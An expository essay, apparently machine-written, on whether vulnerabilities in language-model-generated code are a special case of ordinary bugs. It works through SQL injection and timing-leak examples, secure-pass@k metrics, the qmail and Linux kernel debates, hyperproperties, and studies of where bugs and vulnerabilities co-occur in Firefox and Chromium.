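# Are security flaws in generated code just a special case of ordinary bugs?

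## What counts as a bug, a vulnerability and secure generated code

Language models write a growing share of the world's software, and some of that code does its job but has flaws that attackers can exploit. Programmers tend to treat such flaws as bugs. If they are right, models that make fewer mistakes will also write safer code. Otherwise, security needs separate training and testing, and the code may work less well as a result.

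A very short function shows the difficulty. A web application has to look up a user by name in a database, and a model writes this in Python:

```python
def find_user(conn, username):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE username = '" + username + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The function glues the name into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Suppose there are two tests, one for a user who exists and one for a user who doesn't. The function returns Alice's row for `alice` and nothing for `nobody`, so it passes. Then someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the name field. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

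```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE username = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets the first record in the table, whoever it belongs to. This is SQL injection. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the name apart:

```python
def find_user(conn, username):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE username = ?"
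    return conn.execute(query, (username,)).fetchone()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database treats whatever fills it as data, so no character in the name can change what the command does. Both versions pass the same two tests.

They can differ on harmless input, though. If a user is called O'Reilly, the apostrophe in her name makes the string-built query fail with a syntax error, so the same line can cause both a security hole and an ordinary malfunction. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, uses the same surname to warn against a bad fix. Stripping apostrophes from the input may lower the risk of injection, but the program will then record the wrong name, which is a new malfunction.

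### Flaws and their catalogues

A flaw is any error in a program, whether or not it affects security. An ordinary bug is a flaw that makes a program fail to meet its requirements but has no known security consequence; older studies use the terms "fault" and "defect". For example, `find_user` would have an ordinary bug if it searched the email column by mistake. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone violate a security policy.

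A security policy is usually unwritten. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public register of vulnerabilities, cover violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy". MITRE's *CWE Glossary* says the policy is generally implicit and has to be inferred from the code or the programmer's assumptions. For example, everybody assumed that `find_user` must withhold other people's records, though nobody told the model.

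The word "known" in the definition of an ordinary bug also matters. The CVE Program says that a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. When a researcher works out how to exploit a crash that looked harmless, an ordinary bug becomes a vulnerability even though the code hasn't changed.

Definitions of "vulnerability" vary in scope. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives more than a dozen, ranging from an error in software that permits unintended behaviour to "the inability to withstand adversity". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page by a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists configuration and design decisions among the causes, so some vulnerabilities involve no coding error. Research on generated code mostly deals with the narrower case of flaws in the program text.

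The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts weaknesses by type, while a CVE record describes one vulnerability in one product. `find_user` belongs to the class CWE-89, SQL injection. Another class, CWE-22, is path traversal, in which a file name supplied by a user reaches outside the folder it should stay in. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific vulnerability gets a CVE identifier once it is publicly known. The lookup function will never have a CVE record as a benchmark answer, but the same code in a released product could. Studies that use records of human-written software therefore count vulnerabilities that somebody found and reported, while tests of generated code typically look for CWE classes that the benchmark's designers chose beforehand.

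### Measuring the two properties

Functional correctness means doing what the task asks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, measured functional correctness with unit tests, small automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Those tests leave most possible inputs untried, and none of them has to use malicious input. The string-built lookup would fail a functional test that happened to include the name O'Reilly, so whether a particular vulnerability also shows up as a bug depends partly on who wrote the tests.

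Security tests work the same way but use attacks as inputs. For example, a test might call the function with `x' OR 'a'='a` and check that it returns nothing. Some benchmarks, such as *DualGauge* (2025), run functional and security tests on the same generated program. However, a program can pass its security tests and still be vulnerable to attacks they don't cover. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) divided their tests into a visible set and a hidden set with different variants of the attacks. Among programs that passed every visible test, between 5.6% and 18.8% failed a hidden one, depending on how the model had used the visible tests. They also warn that a test can reject a safe program because the program behaves differently from what the tester expected.

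Many studies check generated code with a static analyser, such as CodeQL or Semgrep, instead of attacking it. A static analyser examines code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns, such as text from a user flowing into a database command. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared both tools with human reviewers, who labelled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the single CWE class that its task targeted. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL caught only 34% of those, and a third of its alarms were false. Semgrep caught 54%, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Semgrep still rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. CodeQL's miss rate was even higher on a set of known Java vulnerabilities,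 where it found 7 of the 81 that its rules should have covered, according to *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026).

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). In a hand-checked sample of 40 programs, 95.0% of its alarms were right and it caught 90.5% of the vulnerable programs. Some of the study's 41 rules came from earlier benchmarks and fitted their scenarios, which probably helped. The sampling also helped, because CodeQL had flagged half of the 40 programs. The percentages imply that 2 of the 20 unflagged programs were vulnerable. If four in five programs were unflagged, the same error rates in each group would mean that CodeQL catches about 70% of vulnerable programs.

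Another option is to ask a second language model for a verdict. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 findings, but it only had to decide whether a reported finding matched a vulnerability already on file. For broader verdicts on code, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges were more likely to overrate generated code than code written by people.

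### From tests to scores

The standard score for functional correctness is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the functional tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs per task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

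The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all incorrect. The formula subtracts this from one and averages over tasks. For k = 1, the result for each task is c/n.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, kept the formula and changed what counts as a success. Let sp be the number of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check:

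$$\text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-sp}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The older measure, the security rate, is the share of generated programs in which a security check finds no vulnerability, whether or not they work. Ten imagined answers to the lookup task show how far apart these numbers can be:

| Number of programs | What they do | Functional tests | Security check |
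|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | use the parameterised query | pass | pass |
| 4 | build the query from strings | pass | fail |
| 2 | contain nothing but `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing | fail | pass |
| 1 | builds the query from strings and searches the wrong column | fail | fail |

Here pass@1 is 70%, the security rate is 50% and secure-pass@1 is 30%. The first two figures are compatible with any secure-pass@1 from 20% to 50%, so measuring it requires running both tests on the same programs.

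Suppose someone then trains the model to write safer code and draws ten new answers. Three use the parameterised query, as before, one builds the query from strings, and six are empty. The security rate rises from 50% to 90%, but pass@1 drops to 40% and secure-pass@1 stays at 30%, so a developer is no better off. The share of working programs that are secure, which Fu and colleagues define as a further metric, also rises, from 3 in 7 to 3 in 4, but only because fewer of the insecure programs work.

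The empty programs are, in a sense, correctly marked as secure, because they do nothing an attacker could exploit. An analyser that looks for a path from the user's text to a database command finds none. An attack test that submits a hostile name gets nothing back, just as it would from the parameterised version. Fu and colleagues show a real model, tuned for security, that answered a request to ping a web address with a few lines of comments. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) includes another example, which kept only an import and a function declaration. For the tuned model, Fu and colleagues measured a security rate of 71.91% and a secure-pass@1 of 29.14%, though broken programs of every sort contribute to that gap, as do the different ways of counting.

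Larger values of k make a model look better than it is. If three out of ten programs are good, secure-pass@5 is 92%. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A developer choosing among five working lookups has no such oracle for security.

Papers name these scores inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. The joint score appears as FS@k in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) and as F&S@1 in *MACGen* (2026). In *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), "Secure-Pass@1" means passing the security tests alone, whereas Fu and colleagues intended the term to require functional correctness too. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) counts a program as secure only if it also passes its functional tests,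 so an empty lookup is insecure. Denominators vary as well. *MACGen* computes its security score only over programs that compile, and one widely used version of the security rate also discards duplicates. Fu and colleagues note that, under this version, nine copies of one vulnerable program plus a single secure program give a rate of 50%.

### What "special case" could mean

Someone who calls vulnerabilities a special case of bugs could be making a claim about definitions, about causes or about skill.

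As a matter of definition, the claim that security flaws are a special case of bugs means that every vulnerability breaks some requirement. One of the definitions NIST lists under *weakness* fits this claim, since it begins "a bug or fault type that can be exploited". Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a requirement. If only the functional tests count, it is false, because the string-built lookup passes them. If unstated expectations also count, the lookup breaks one and the claim is close to true by stipulation. This wider sense seems the natural one, since no client who ordered a lookup wanted it to leak data.

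The claim about cause is that the same errors and conditions, such as haste, tangled code or a misunderstood library, produce both kinds of flaw. `find_user` is ambiguous evidence for this. The same line leaks records and fails on the name O'Reilly, which suggests a common cause. But MITRE distinguishes behaviour that a developer attempted and got wrong from behaviour that the developer never attempted, and the lookup makes no attempt to handle special characters.

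The claim that security flaws are a special case of ordinary bugs can be read as a claim about skill, meaning that a model uses the same ability, and the same internal representation, to avoid both. Test scores are only indirect evidence for this, so some researchers have looked inside the models. For instance, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) find in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that models often represent a security flaw internally while writing it.

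The claim about definitions can be true while the claims about cause and skill are false. Imagine that a programmer who has never thought about attackers writes code to open whichever image a user names from a folder. The code works for every honest request, but being careful about those requests wouldn't lead her to block `../../secrets.txt`, a name that points outside the folder to elsewhere on the disk. Her program breaks an implicit requirement, so by definition it has a flaw. But she didn't make the kind of slip that causes ordinary bugs, and more practice at serving images correctly wouldn't teach her to prevent this flaw. The two kinds of flaw can also share a cause but take different skills to prevent. A tight deadline, for example, may lead a programmer to produce both, even though she needs quite different knowledge to avoid each.

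## Three answers to the question and what each predicts

Programmers argued about whether security flaws are ordinary bugs long before language models wrote code. Some hold that a security flaw is a bug like any other. Others see security as a separate requirement, which a program can fail even if it does everything else right. A middle position is that the answer depends on the CWE class.

### Security flaws are bugs

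Bernstein (2007) argues that security flaws are bugs by definition. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* defines a bug as a software feature that violates the user's requirements, and a security hole as one that violates the user's security requirements. Since security requirements are among the user's requirements, every security hole is a bug.

That settles only the claim about definitions, but Bernstein also had a track record. He wrote qmail in the 1990s because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular program for moving email between servers. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a hole in qmail. By 2007 more than a million servers ran it and, by his account, nobody had found a hole, so he raised the offer to $1,000. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, whereas Sendmail's release notes from the same years list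 hundreds. He attributed the absence of holes to the low bug count. qmail also ran its parts with minimal privileges, a standard precaution that he concluded "didn't help at all". Nearly all the code handled users' mail, so a bug almost anywhere could have exposed that mail.

qmail's record fits the view, but it is only one program, and its author, Bernstein, was unusually security-minded. He looked for bugs with attackers in mind, so we can't tell from qmail whether caring only about correctness would have been enough.

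His examples of individual bugs are better evidence. An early version of qmail copied the user's account name into the "From" line of outgoing messages without checking whether it needed quoting. Ordinary names worked, but a name with parentheses in it would have come out wrong, and Bernstein's tests contained no such name. The Unix program `logger`, meanwhile, handed text to a system function in a position where a percent sign starts a formatting command:

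```c
syslog(pri, buf);         /* wrong */
syslog(pri, "%s", buf);   /* right */
```

A test can distinguish these lines only if its text contains a percent sign. Bernstein reported the `logger` bug in 1996, four years before most programmers appreciated how dangerous such bugs could be. The "From" line had an ordinary bug and `logger` had a potential vulnerability, but in both, as in `find_user`, the programmer pasted text into a place where some characters have a special meaning. Bernstein's remedy is to turn every quoting rule into a test, which would catch all three bugs.

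Linus Torvalds, who created and maintains the Linux kernel, took a similar position. In an email thread about a kernel release, Torvalds (2008) called security bugs "normal bugs" and refused to label their fixes as security fixes. He wrote that developers often fix a bug without realising it could have been a security issue, so people who install only the labelled fixes would miss those fixes. He also thought the boring bugs mattered more because there are so many of them.

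Nine years later, Torvalds (2017) objected to kernel patches that could halt the machine when a program broke a new memory-safety rule, and told their author to repeat the mantra "security problems are just bugs". In a calmer email four days later, he explained that a security specialist feels finished once a check stops a bad memory access, while a developer sees the access as a symptom and still has to find the bug. For the user, he added, there was almost never an attacker, just an old bug that the new check had exposed.

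The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* gives a further reason. The kernel sits beneath every other program, so almost any bug in it might help an attacker, and the people fixing a bug often can't tell whether it would. The team that assigns CVE numbers therefore errs on the side of caution and assigns one to any bug fix it identifies.

This argument is strong for kernels and weaker elsewhere. A wrong total in a spreadsheet rarely gives anyone control of the machine. Even in the kernel, whether a bug is a security flaw depends on whether an adversary can reach the machine running the code. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, pointed out in the same 2008 thread that a bug which lets a local user gain extra privileges is irrelevant to security on a computing cluster with no connection to the internet.

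By 2026 kernel developers needed to write such distinctions down, because people with automated tools were sending them large numbers of supposed security reports. Tarreau (2026) described his patch to the documentation as an attempt to distinguish security bugs from other bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* classifies a memory error as a regular bug if an attacker can trigger it only through a malicious file-system image, since mounting an image takes an administrator's privileges. If an ordinary user could trigger a similar error and read someone else's data, it would be a vulnerability. Torvalds's slogan still holds, because the programmer's mistake may be identical in the two cases, but nobody can tell from the code alone whether a bug is a vulnerability.

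Bernstein also concluded that building a secure system is easier than building a bug-free one. He describes a program that converts JPEG images to bitmaps. An attacker who supplies a malicious image could exploit a bug to take complete control of the converter. But if the converter runs in a sandbox where it can only read the image and write the bitmap, the attacker controls only the resulting picture, which he could already control by choosing the image. The bug remains but is no longer a security hole. So even if every hole is a bug, a developer can remove holes without making the code more correct.

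### Security is a separate requirement

*Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) represents what a program should do and what it actually does as two overlapping circles. An ordinary bug is usually behaviour that the specification calls for and the program gets wrong or leaves out. Security bugs tend to be things the program does that nobody asked for. One example is a media player that plays every file correctly but writes an unencrypted copy to the disk while doing so. A tester who checks the sound and picture would miss the copy, which a software pirate could find.

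Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Red-Team Application Security Testing* describes a similar case, in which a mail program stored messages where any attacker on the system could read them as they were being written. Testers had probably written and sent mail with it thousands of times.

The circles describe what testers miss better than they describe two kinds of error. A text editor that leaves temporary files behind until the disk is full does something extra, but no attacker is involved. Some security flaws are also omissions, such as a missing password check. What testers miss still matters for language models, since most functional benchmarks check for expected output, as those testers did.

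### An opponent who chooses the input

A deeper argument for separating security from correctness is that bad inputs can come from an attacker who chooses them. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a British bank that encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check PINs at night, when the bank's central computers were busy. The system worked for every customer with an unaltered card, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money.

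Most of Anderson and Needham's cases are cryptographic protocols, exchanges of two to five messages by which computers identify each other. Needham had co-designed one with three messages, and nobody noticed for seventeen years that an attacker could sit between the two parties and pose as one of them. Bernstein's advice to write less code doesn't help with a protocol that fits on three lines. Anderson and Needham attribute the difficulty to the opponent, who makes the network behave like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong" at the worst possible moment. By contrast, Schneier (2001) writes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that someone writing a merely reliable program has to cope with random errors.

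A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a function fails on one input in a million, and a tester tries 1,000 inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the chance that at least one test finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. For an even chance, the tester would need about 693,000 inputs. If honest users' inputs are just as random, they meet the fault once in a million calls, which is good enough for many programs. An attacker who has read the code submits the bad input on the first try. Even one who guesses blindly needs only a million attempts on average, and at 100 attempts per second that takes less than three hours.

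Suppose the function has ten such faults, each with its own trigger, and someone fixes nine of them. Honest users now see one call in a million fail instead of one in 100,000. Code can therefore become much more reliable while staying almost as easy to attack, because an attacker who knows the remaining trigger still succeeds on the first try.

Attackers can create rare conditions as well as choose rare inputs. On the kernel mailing list, Kletnieks (2008) answered someone who saw no reason to fix a bug that didn't arise under a normal workload. He wrote that if the bug needs 10,000 running processes and the machine has 400, the attacker just starts another 9,600.

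A defender of the view that security flaws are bugs can accept this arithmetic. An attacker and an unlucky user run into the same fault, and fixing it guards against both. Good testers also choose their inputs deliberately, trying empty strings, enormous numbers and names like O'Reilly, and code that handles every input correctly is safe whichever one an attacker chooses. Anderson and Needham call the protocol failures bugs, and their main advice, to be explicit about goals and assumptions, would suit any engineer. The calculation therefore doesn't refute the claim about perfect code, but it weakens the claim about better code, which is the one that matters for models that improve gradually.

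### Requirements that no single run can break

There is one sort of security requirement for which even perfect answers to every input aren't enough. Consider a password check:

```python
def check(guess, password):
    if len(guess) != len(password):
        return False
    for i in range(len(password)):
        if guess[i] != password[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

A password check that compares letters in order and stops at the first wrong one returns `True` for the right password and `False` for everything else, so it passes any functional test of its output. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, which leaks information about the password. Suppose the password has eight lowercase letters and an attacker can measure how many comparisons each guess takes. She tries each letter in the first position until one takes an extra comparison,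 then moves on to the second position, and so on. For the last letter, she tries each option until the check returns `True`. She needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26⁸, about 209 billion, without the timing. On a real machine the differences are tiny and noisy, so she would have to repeat her measurements many times.

Two runs with four-letter passwords show where it comes from:

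| Password | Guess | Answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | raaa | False | 2 |
| lily | raaa | False | 1 |

Neither row is wrong by itself. The answers are correct, and there is nothing suspicious about an answer that takes two comparisons, or one. The trouble is that the attacker sent the same guess, got the same answer and saw different times, so the time told her something about the password. The requirement has to mention two runs at once. For every guess g and every two passwords p and q,

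$$\text{answer}(g,p)=\text{answer}(g,q)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{time}(g,p)=\text{time}(g,q)$$

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. A trace is a record of one run of a program. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program with the set of traces T satisfies the property P if every one of its traces is acceptable:

$$T \subseteq P$$

A hyperproperty H is a set of trace properties, in other words a set of sets of traces. A program satisfies it if its whole collection of traces is one of the acceptable collections:

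$$T \in H$$

No trace property, however clever, can catch the leak. A checker could compare all the letters at once and then wait, so that every answer takes exactly two units of time. Its timing would reveal nothing, so a trace property that captured "no timing leak" would have to accept all of its runs. The same goes for checkers that always take one unit, or three, or four. But with guesses of the right length, every run of the leaky `check` is also a run of one of these harmless checkers. The first row of the table, for example, is a run of the one that always takes two units. The trace property would therefore accept every run of `check`, and so accept `check` itself, even though it leaks.

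Speeding up code without changing its outputs may make it insecure, even if every run still meets the specification. Suppose a specification lets the checker take anywhere from one to four units, chosen at random without regard to the password. The timing again gives no information about the password. A programmer then writes `check`, which always stays within the permitted range but leaks information through its timing. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that narrowing down a system's behaviour preserves trace properties but not always hyperproperties, so a secure design can turn into an insecure program without breaking a rule about any single run.

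Hyperproperties don't cleanly separate security from correctness, however. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include service level agreements, such as a promise about average response time, which also depend on many runs but needn't involve an attacker. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness as another example. Many security policies are also plain trace properties. When `find_user` returns a stranger's record to an attacker, one run is enough to show the violation.

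Tools that engineers already use to verify industrial designs can also check the hyperproperties that express security conditions, as Schneider explains in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*. They do this through self-composition, which means running two copies of a program side by side and treating the pair as one larger run. The password check would immediately fail such a test. But someone has to think of writing the test, and a benchmark that compares one output with one expected answer will never catch the leak.

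### The reply from a full specification

A general answer to the case for separate requirements is that a full specification would include them. It would require that the media player not leave unencrypted copies, that a PIN belong to the account, and that response times not depend on the password. A program that breaks any of these rules has a bug. Bernstein concedes that a complete list of requirements is hard to write, especially in areas the user hasn't thought through. He argues that this isn't the main problem, because existing software fails even the most obvious security requirements.

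He has a point about obvious requirements. Nobody needs a longer specification to know that a mail server shouldn't give strangers control of the machine. The reply is less convincing for less obvious requirements, because full specifications hardly exist. The kernel's threat model, a serious attempt by experts, entitles every user to a "fair share" of the machine's resources. In June 2026 a developer observed that unfairness in the scheduler, which divides up processor time, would then count as a security bug. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, told him on the mailing list to use his best judgement.

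Requirements also change while the code stays the same. qmail accepted messages before checking that the recipient existed, and sent a notice back if delivery failed. If a spammer had forged the sender's address, the notice went to someone who hadn't sent the message. In *security based on whose definition ?*, a reader's comment on Bernstein's paper, copsewood (2007) remarked that people might have accepted this ten years earlier but now regarded it as a form of spam relay. Bernstein didn't count it as a security bug. A full specification would settle which of them was right, but they would first have to agree on what to put in it.

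People who think security is separate can accept the reply without giving up their view, because it makes "correct code is secure" a true claim that no test measures. In practice, a model gets a partial specification: a prompt, perhaps some surrounding code, and, in training or evaluation, a handful of tests. The remaining dispute is whether a model that gets better at meeting the stated requirements also gets better at meeting the unstated ones.

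### It depends on the CWE class

The two camps tend to argue from different examples, so each may be right about its own. Torvalds works on a kernel written mostly in C, where a typical vulnerability is a buffer overflow. The statement `x[i] = m` should store a value in the list `x`. If `i` is too large, the program may overwrite unrelated memory, including the address where it will continue running. An attacker can use this to take control. An honest user with an unusually long name can crash the program the same way, so a programmer has reason to prevent the overflow even if she never thinks about attackers.

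Compare a function that lets customers download their invoices:

```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return invoices[invoice_id]
```

Code that looks up invoices by number without checking who owns them will give customers their own invoices, but it will also give them anyone else's if they type in the number. The only flaw is the missing line that would check ownership, and honest use will never reveal it. Weak ciphers are similar. DES, a standard from the 1970s, encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, but its keys are so short that an attacker can try them all. A test that encrypts a message and checks that it decrypts to the original will pass for both DES and a modern cipher.

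Synopsys' *software security testing* puts missing access control among "design-level" problems, which it describes as the hardest category to handle and particularly hard to find automatically. This fits the idea that such flaws need different expertise. The guide is weak evidence for how common they are, because Synopsys sells security testing.

A natural way to sort the classes is by whether an honest user could ever run into the flaw. Buffer overflows would then count as ordinary bugs, while missing permission checks, weak ciphers and timing leaks would not. SQL injection is harder to place because the answer depends on the input. O'Reilly ran into it by accident in `find_user`, where the input was a name. If a function builds its query from a customer number instead, honest users type only digits and never trigger the flaw, though it is still CWE-89.

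The wording of a task can also affect whether a flaw counts as an ordinary bug. If the request for `download_invoice` had said that customers may see only their own invoices, leaving out the check would be an ordinary failure, and a functional test could catch it. So the CWE class is a rough guide at best, because the inputs and instructions matter too. The classes also have to be sorted before the results are known for the view to predict anything, since someone who sorts them afterward can explain any pattern.

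### What each answer predicts

Bernstein's definition makes no prediction, because it would hold whatever the data showed. The predictions come from the claims about cause and skill. If the same slips produce both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, files with many bugs should also have many vulnerabilities, and the two should have similar histories. If vulnerabilities come from overlooking attackers, they should be concentrated in code that handles secrets or untrusted input, even if that code is otherwise good. File-level data can make bugs and vulnerabilities look more closely related than they are, because longer files have more of both.

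For language models, the share of working programs that are secure is a better measure to track than secure-pass@1. Secure-pass@1 equals that share multiplied by pass@1, so it can rise just because more programs work, which makes a rise nearly useless for telling the answers apart. If the share stays at 60% while pass@1 climbs from 50% to 90%, secure-pass@1 goes up from 30% to 54%, although the model has learned nothing about security. If avoiding vulnerabilities is part of writing correct code, the share should rise along with pass@1. If security is a separate skill, the share may stay flat until someone trains the model for it.

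Studies of model internals can test the claim about skill more directly. A direction is a vector in a model's internal activations along which two kinds of text or code differ, such as buggy and correct programs. If a single skill underlies both security and correctness, the direction for buggy code should also pick out vulnerable code. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether security and correctness change together.

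A security intervention is any training, prompting, decoding or steering method meant to make generated code less vulnerable. If writing secure code and writing correct code are the same skill, a good intervention should also make code more correct, or at least no less correct. If they are separate skills, an intervention could improve security alone. It could also reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but it wouldn't have to, since learning a second skill need not damage the first. An improvement in security alone doesn't prove that the skills are separate, because an intervention can also act like Bernstein's sandbox and remove security holes while leaving the bugs in place.

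| | Security flaws are bugs | Security is a separate requirement | It depends on the CWE class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared location | Vulnerabilities sit in the files with the most ordinary bugs, even after allowing for file size | Vulnerabilities sit where code handles secrets or untrusted input, whatever its bug count | Memory errors follow ordinary bugs; missing permission checks don't |
| Shared causes | The same slips, haste and complexity produce both | Programmers overlook attackers or never learn what security requires | Slips explain buffer overflows; oversights explain missing checks and weak ciphers |
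| Improvement with model ability | The share of working programs that are secure rises with pass@1 | That share stays flat or lags unless someone trains for security | Some classes nearly disappear from working programs while others persist |
| Internal representation | One direction largely covers buggy and vulnerable code | Vulnerable code has its own direction, and steering can change security alone | Directions differ by class, and some lie close to the one for ordinary bugs |
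| Effect of interventions | Security training helps correctness or leaves it alone, and training for correctness helps security | Security can improve alone, possibly at a capability cost | Gains and costs vary by class, and training on one class may not help with another |

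## Do bugs and vulnerabilities occur in the same files?

If bugs and vulnerabilities share a cause, files with many ordinary bugs should also have many vulnerabilities. Researchers can check this because large software projects record which files each fix changed. Two teams did so for web browsers. The first found that a model built to find buggy files was also good at finding vulnerable ones, but the second concluded that bugs and vulnerabilities are "empirically dissimilar groups".

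### The overlap in Firefox

Shin and Williams, in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, studied Firefox 2.0, which had 11,051 files and over two million lines of code. They collected the bug reports that developers had resolved with a patch between that release and Firefox 3.0, and called a file faulty if any of the patches changed it. Since the database also held requests for new features, they sorted 600 reports by hand and trained a text classifier to sort the rest. To find vulnerable files, they traced Mozilla's security advisories to the related bug reports and marked the files changed by the patches for those reports.

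They counted 2,261 faulty files and 363 vulnerable ones, and 294 files were both. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Firefox 2.0 files | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 294 | 1,967 | 13% |
| Not faulty | 69 | 8,721 | 0.8% |

If the two kinds of flaw were scattered independently, about 2,261 × 363 / 11,051 ≈ 74 files would have both. The real number is four times that. The odds ratio, which divides the odds that a faulty file is vulnerable by the odds for the other files, is

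$$\frac{294 \times 8721}{1967 \times 69} \approx 19$$

Some of this overlap may come from counting the same flaw as both a fault and a vulnerability. Vulnerability reports were in the same database as all other reports, and Shin and Williams don't mention removing them from the fault counts. But the association would disappear only if 227 of the 294 shared files had no faults other than their vulnerabilities. That seems unlikely, because the median vulnerable file had eight faults in the previous release, compared with four for the median faulty file and none for the median file with neither kind of flaw.

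Shin and Williams then trained a model to predict which files were faulty, using general measurements such as a file's length, how often developers had changed it in the past year and its number of faults in the previous release. When they tested it on files it hadn't seen, it flagged a third of them. These included 74% of the faulty files and 92% of the vulnerable ones, even though the model hadn't been trained to find vulnerabilities. Of the flagged files, 47% were faulty but only 9% were vulnerable.

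A second model, trained on the vulnerable files, found 84% of them with a precision of 12%. Adjusting its threshold brought its results close to the fault model's. Shin and Williams report its precision at that threshold as both 3% and 9%, but only 9% makes sense, since 3% would mean flagging nearly every file in Firefox. In later work they compared the models at the same recall, 83%, and precision was 11% for the fault model and 12% for the vulnerability model, so a team could use one in place of the other.

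This is good evidence that the two kinds of flaw occur in similar files. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing special about vulnerabilities, because both models used only general measurements. The second model could not learn, for example, that files that parse web pages are riskier than files that draw buttons.

### The Chromium comparison

In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. They traced 703 vulnerabilities to the files developers changed to fix them. They then chose five releases, about a year apart, from 2010 to 2014. For each file in each release, they counted the bugs reported in the year before the release and the vulnerabilities reported in the year after.

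In every release, the files that turned out to be vulnerable had already had more bugs on average than the other files. The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.74 for the first release, 0.57 for the second, and between 0.29 and 0.39 for the others. By their calculation, the average vulnerable file had more bugs than 77% of the other files when d was 0.74, and more than 61% when d was 0.29.

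Camilo and colleagues call this association weak because the two groups overlap so much. Many files with a lot of bugs never had a known vulnerability, and many vulnerable files had few bugs. But by the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so "weak" understates the association in the first two releases.

They imagined a security audit with time to inspect only 20 files. They ranked files of at least 25 lines by bugs per line, and separately by vulnerabilities per line. In each of the five releases, the top 20 files on the two lists had no overlap.

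### Long files have more of everything

The median Firefox file with neither faults nor vulnerabilities had 33 lines of code, compared with 193 for faulty files and 363 for vulnerable ones. File length alone can produce a large overlap between faulty and vulnerable files.

Imagine a project with 8,000 short files and 2,000 long ones. Among files of the same length, having a bug makes no difference to the chance of having a vulnerability:

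| Imagined files | Number | Faulty | Vulnerable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 40 (0.5%) | 2 |
| Long | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 300 (15%) | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 340 (3.4%) | 242 |

If the two kinds of flaw were independent across the whole project (bottom row), we would expect 68 files to have both, but 242 do. The odds ratio is about 11 for the whole project, but exactly 1 among the short files and among the long ones.

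Some of Firefox's odds ratio of 19 must be due to file length, though we can't tell how much from Shin and Williams's totals. Their fault model flagged a third of the files, but those files contained 67% of the code. A reviewer would therefore have to read two thirds of Firefox's code to cover 92% of its vulnerable files, which saves much less work than the file counts suggest.

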